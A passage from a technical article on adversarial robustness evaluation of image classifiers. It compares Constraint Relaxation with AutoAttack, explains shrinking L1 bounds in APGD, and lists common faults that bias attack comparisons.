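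Pan and colleagues justify the looser bound partly by its larger volume. In n dimensions, relaxing ε to ε + α enlarges the search region by a factor of ((ε + α)/ε)ⁿ. For a 32 × 32 colour image, raising the bound from 8 to 12 gives a factor of about 10⁵⁴¹. But even raising it from 8 to 8.25 gives a factor of about 10⁴¹, so volume is a poor guide to how much a relaxation will help, and the experiments are better evidence.

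### Results on 105 robust models

Pan and colleagues compared Constraint Relaxation with AutoAttack on 105 robust models from RobustBench, using ε = 8/255 for CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 and 4/255 for ImageNet. Constraint Relaxation had the higher success rate on 95 of them: 54 of 60 CIFAR-10 models, 28 of 30 CIFAR-100 models and 13 of 15 ImageNet models. On average, it used about 38 times fewer forward passes and 16 times fewer backward passes than AutoAttack.

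The gains in attack success were usually small. On the top CIFAR-10 model, accuracy fell from 73.71% under AutoAttack to 73.59%, a difference of about 12 images in 10,000. The largest gap among the 50 models listed individually was 0.71 percentage points. On the top ImageNet model, AutoAttack was slightly stronger, reducing accuracy to 59.64% compared with 59.70%.

Small differences between attacks can still be real. On one CIFAR-10 model, Constraint Relaxation succeeded on every image where AutoAttack did, plus 18 more. Pan and colleagues reran AutoAttack on those 18 images with 100 random seeds. It failed every time on 10 of them, and its success rate over all 18 was about 13%. On a second model, Constraint Relaxation succeeded on 15 images where AutoAttack failed, and failed on 5 where AutoAttack succeeded. If the attacks were equally strong, a split at least that uneven would occur by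 chance about 4% of the time.

The savings in computation are smaller when Constraint Relaxation is compared with AutoAttack's individual attacks. Most of AutoAttack's forward passes go to Square Attack, which changes square patches at random and uses no gradients. On the first of these two models, the strongest individual attack was a version of APGD, which left 67.78% accuracy after 649 forward and 642 backward passes per image. Constraint Relaxation left 67.55% accuracy with about 6 times fewer forward passes (104) and 10 times fewer backward passes (62).

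Even these counts are hard to reconcile with the printed algorithm. If the attack had run 150 iterations for just one target class on each of the 67.55% of images that withstood it, the average would be at least 101 backward passes, not 62. The published code probably stops earlier on some images, so it is a better starting point than the printed algorithm for reproducing the savings.

### What relaxing the bound contributed

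Pan and colleagues also ran the attack with a fixed bound, keeping all other settings the same. The table shows the accuracy of six models under each attack, including AutoAttack's results from their main test. Lower accuracy means a stronger attack.

| Model | AutoAttack | Fixed bound | Relaxed bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, first | 73.71% | 73.71% | 73.59% |
| CIFAR-10, second | 72.08% | 72.12% | 71.85% |
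| CIFAR-10, third | 71.59% | 71.61% | 71.42% |
| CIFAR-100, first | 42.67% | 42.76% | 42.57% |
| CIFAR-100, second | 39.18% | 39.27% | 39.13% |
| CIFAR-100, third | 38.83% | 38.85% | 38.67% |

Relaxing the bound reduced accuracy by 0.12 to 0.27 percentage points, or 12 to 27 images in 10,000. With a fixed bound, the attack was no stronger than AutoAttack on any of the six models. The moving bound therefore seems to explain the higher success rate. It probably doesn't explain much of the saving in computation, because the fixed-bound version used the same number of iterations, targets and restarts.

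The experiment removed the looser and tighter phases together, so it can't show which of them helped. This matters for growing bounds because the bound grows, very briefly, when it returns from 4 to 8 in the first cycle. A better test would remove each phase separately.

The benefit also depended on the rest of the attack. When Pan and colleagues added relaxation to the APGD part of AutoAttack, accuracy fell by only 0.03 points on one model and 0.05 on another.

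### A shrinking L1 bound

*Mind the Box* (Croce and Hein, 2021) shrinks the bound in a simpler way. Its version of APGD for the L1 norm spends the first 30% of its iterations within a radius of 3ε, the next 30% within 2ε and the last 40% within ε. Each time the radius shrinks, the attack projects the highest-loss image from the previous phase into the smaller region and continues from there. In the paper's main tests, ε was 12 on the 0-to-1 pixel scale, which is enough to change 12 values from 0 to 1.

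The L1 norm gives a specific reason to start with a loose bound. It limits the sum of the absolute changes to all pixel values, so an attack at the bound can only change a new value by reducing its changes to others. The strongest perturbations probably change few values and lie on the edges of the allowed region, where an attack can take many iterations to find them. A larger radius puts the same points inside the region, where they are easier to reach.

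When the radius shrinks, the L1 projection reduces each change by the same amount, stopping at zero, which removes the smaller changes. Suppose three values have changed by 0.9, 0.5 and 0.2, and the radius shrinks from 1.6 to 0.8. Subtracting 0.3 gives 0.6, 0.2 and 0, which add up to 0.8. The attack was able to try all three changes under the larger radius, and the two largest remain after projection.

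Croce and Hein compared the shrinking version with the same attack at a single radius. Each ran for 100 iterations on 1,000 images against each of two CIFAR-10 models. The shrinking version reached a higher loss and reduced accuracy further on both models, although only its last 40 iterations produced images within ε. This comparison is cleaner than the one with AutoAttack because both attacks used the same number of iterations and were otherwise very similar. But it covers only two models, and the results appear only as plotted curves.

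Another reason the attack outperforms older L1 attacks is that they projected onto the L1 ball and then clipped to the pixel range, which can leave part of the bound unused. Suppose two values start at 0.9 and 0.5, the proposed change to each is 0.6, and ε is also 0.6. Projecting first gives a change of 0.3 to each, and clipping then cuts the first change to 0.1, for a total of 0.4. The exact projection onto the intersection of the L1 ball and the pixel range gives changes of 0.1 and 0.5, which use the full 0.6. A comparison of L1 schedules should use the exact projection throughout, because otherwise a schedule may look poor only because the projection was.

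The L1 result may not carry over to L∞. An L∞ clip treats each value separately, so, unlike under L1, pixels don't share a budget that a looser bound could expand. A looser bound can still help by changing the gradients the attack encounters, which may be why Constraint Relaxation produced some improvement.

### Why both directions can be right

In a test at a fixed ε, only the final image has to obey the bound. Intermediate images can exceed it without penalty, so starting with a larger bound makes sense if the attack then succeeds more often.

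An attack that aims for small distortion and stops at its first success should start with a bound too small to fool the model and increase it. In the two-class example, where the score starts at 10 and falls by 4 per pixel step, Constraint Relaxation with ε = 8 would first move 4 pixel steps, cause an error, and return that change. An attack whose bound grows one pixel step at a time would return a 3-step change. Both changes are within the 8/255 limit.

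An attack that starts with a loose bound can also find small distortions if it continues after its first success, as Mura and colleagues' version of FMN does. Whether it is better to grow or shrink the bound therefore depends on the stopping rule as well as the aim.

A growing attack could also use relaxation by letting the working image exceed ε_t for a few iterations at each stage, then clipping a copy to ε_t before testing it. The returned distortion would still be at most ε_t. This would require an extra forward pass whenever the copy differs from the working image, and nobody appears to have tested whether the gain justifies the extra computation.

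### Common faults and their effects

Several errors bias a comparison in a predictable direction.

| Fault | Effect |
|---|---|
| The growing bound never restricts the steps | Hides any difference, because both attacks produce the same images |
| The code clips around the latest image instead of the original | Inflates the success rate, because perturbations can exceed ε_max |
| The results give ε_max as the distortion | Overstates distortion, especially for attacks that stop early |
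| The average distortion leaves out failures | Understates distortion, usually most for the weaker attack |
| One attack gets more passes or more tuning | Favours that attack |
| The model's gradients mislead the attack | Makes the model look too robust, with an unpredictable effect on the ranking of the attacks |

Clipping around the wrong image and reporting ε_max as the distortion can be worse together than either mistake alone. With stages of 2, 4 and 8, the clipping mistake can change a pixel value by 14, as shown earlier, but readers will see a high success rate at an apparent 8/255. ε_max usually overstates the distortion, but here it understates it. Measuring the returned image against the original exposes both mistakes.

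Misleading gradients are harder to detect because the code can be correct. Some defences make the loss flat or irregular without removing the adversarial examples, so a gradient attack searches in the wrong places. A growing attack then keeps raising its bound and returns large distances that look like evidence of robustness.

Croce and Hein tested a model with this problem that classified 79.4% of the original images correctly. At an L1 bound of 12, three gradient attacks reduced its accuracy to between 72.6% and 78.9%, and their own APGD reduced it to 41.4%. Square Attack, which uses only the model's outputs, reduced it to 20.2%. APGD was stronger than Square Attack on each of the other 11 models.

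A tester should therefore run at least one attack that doesn't use gradients at ε_max. If that attack fools the model on many images where the growing and fixed attacks both fail, their curves are weak evidence of the model's robustness and may rank the two attacks in the wrong order.

Another check is to let each attack change pixels over their full range. The attack can then turn the image into any other image, so it should succeed every time. Cinà and colleagues treat a lower success rate as a sign that something is wrong with how the attack is applied. In their ImageNet tests, an L0 attack called VFGA succeeded on only 63.6% of images without a limit. Passing this check doesn't rule out misleading gradients, because an attack can succeed with large changes and still fail to find small ones that would also work.
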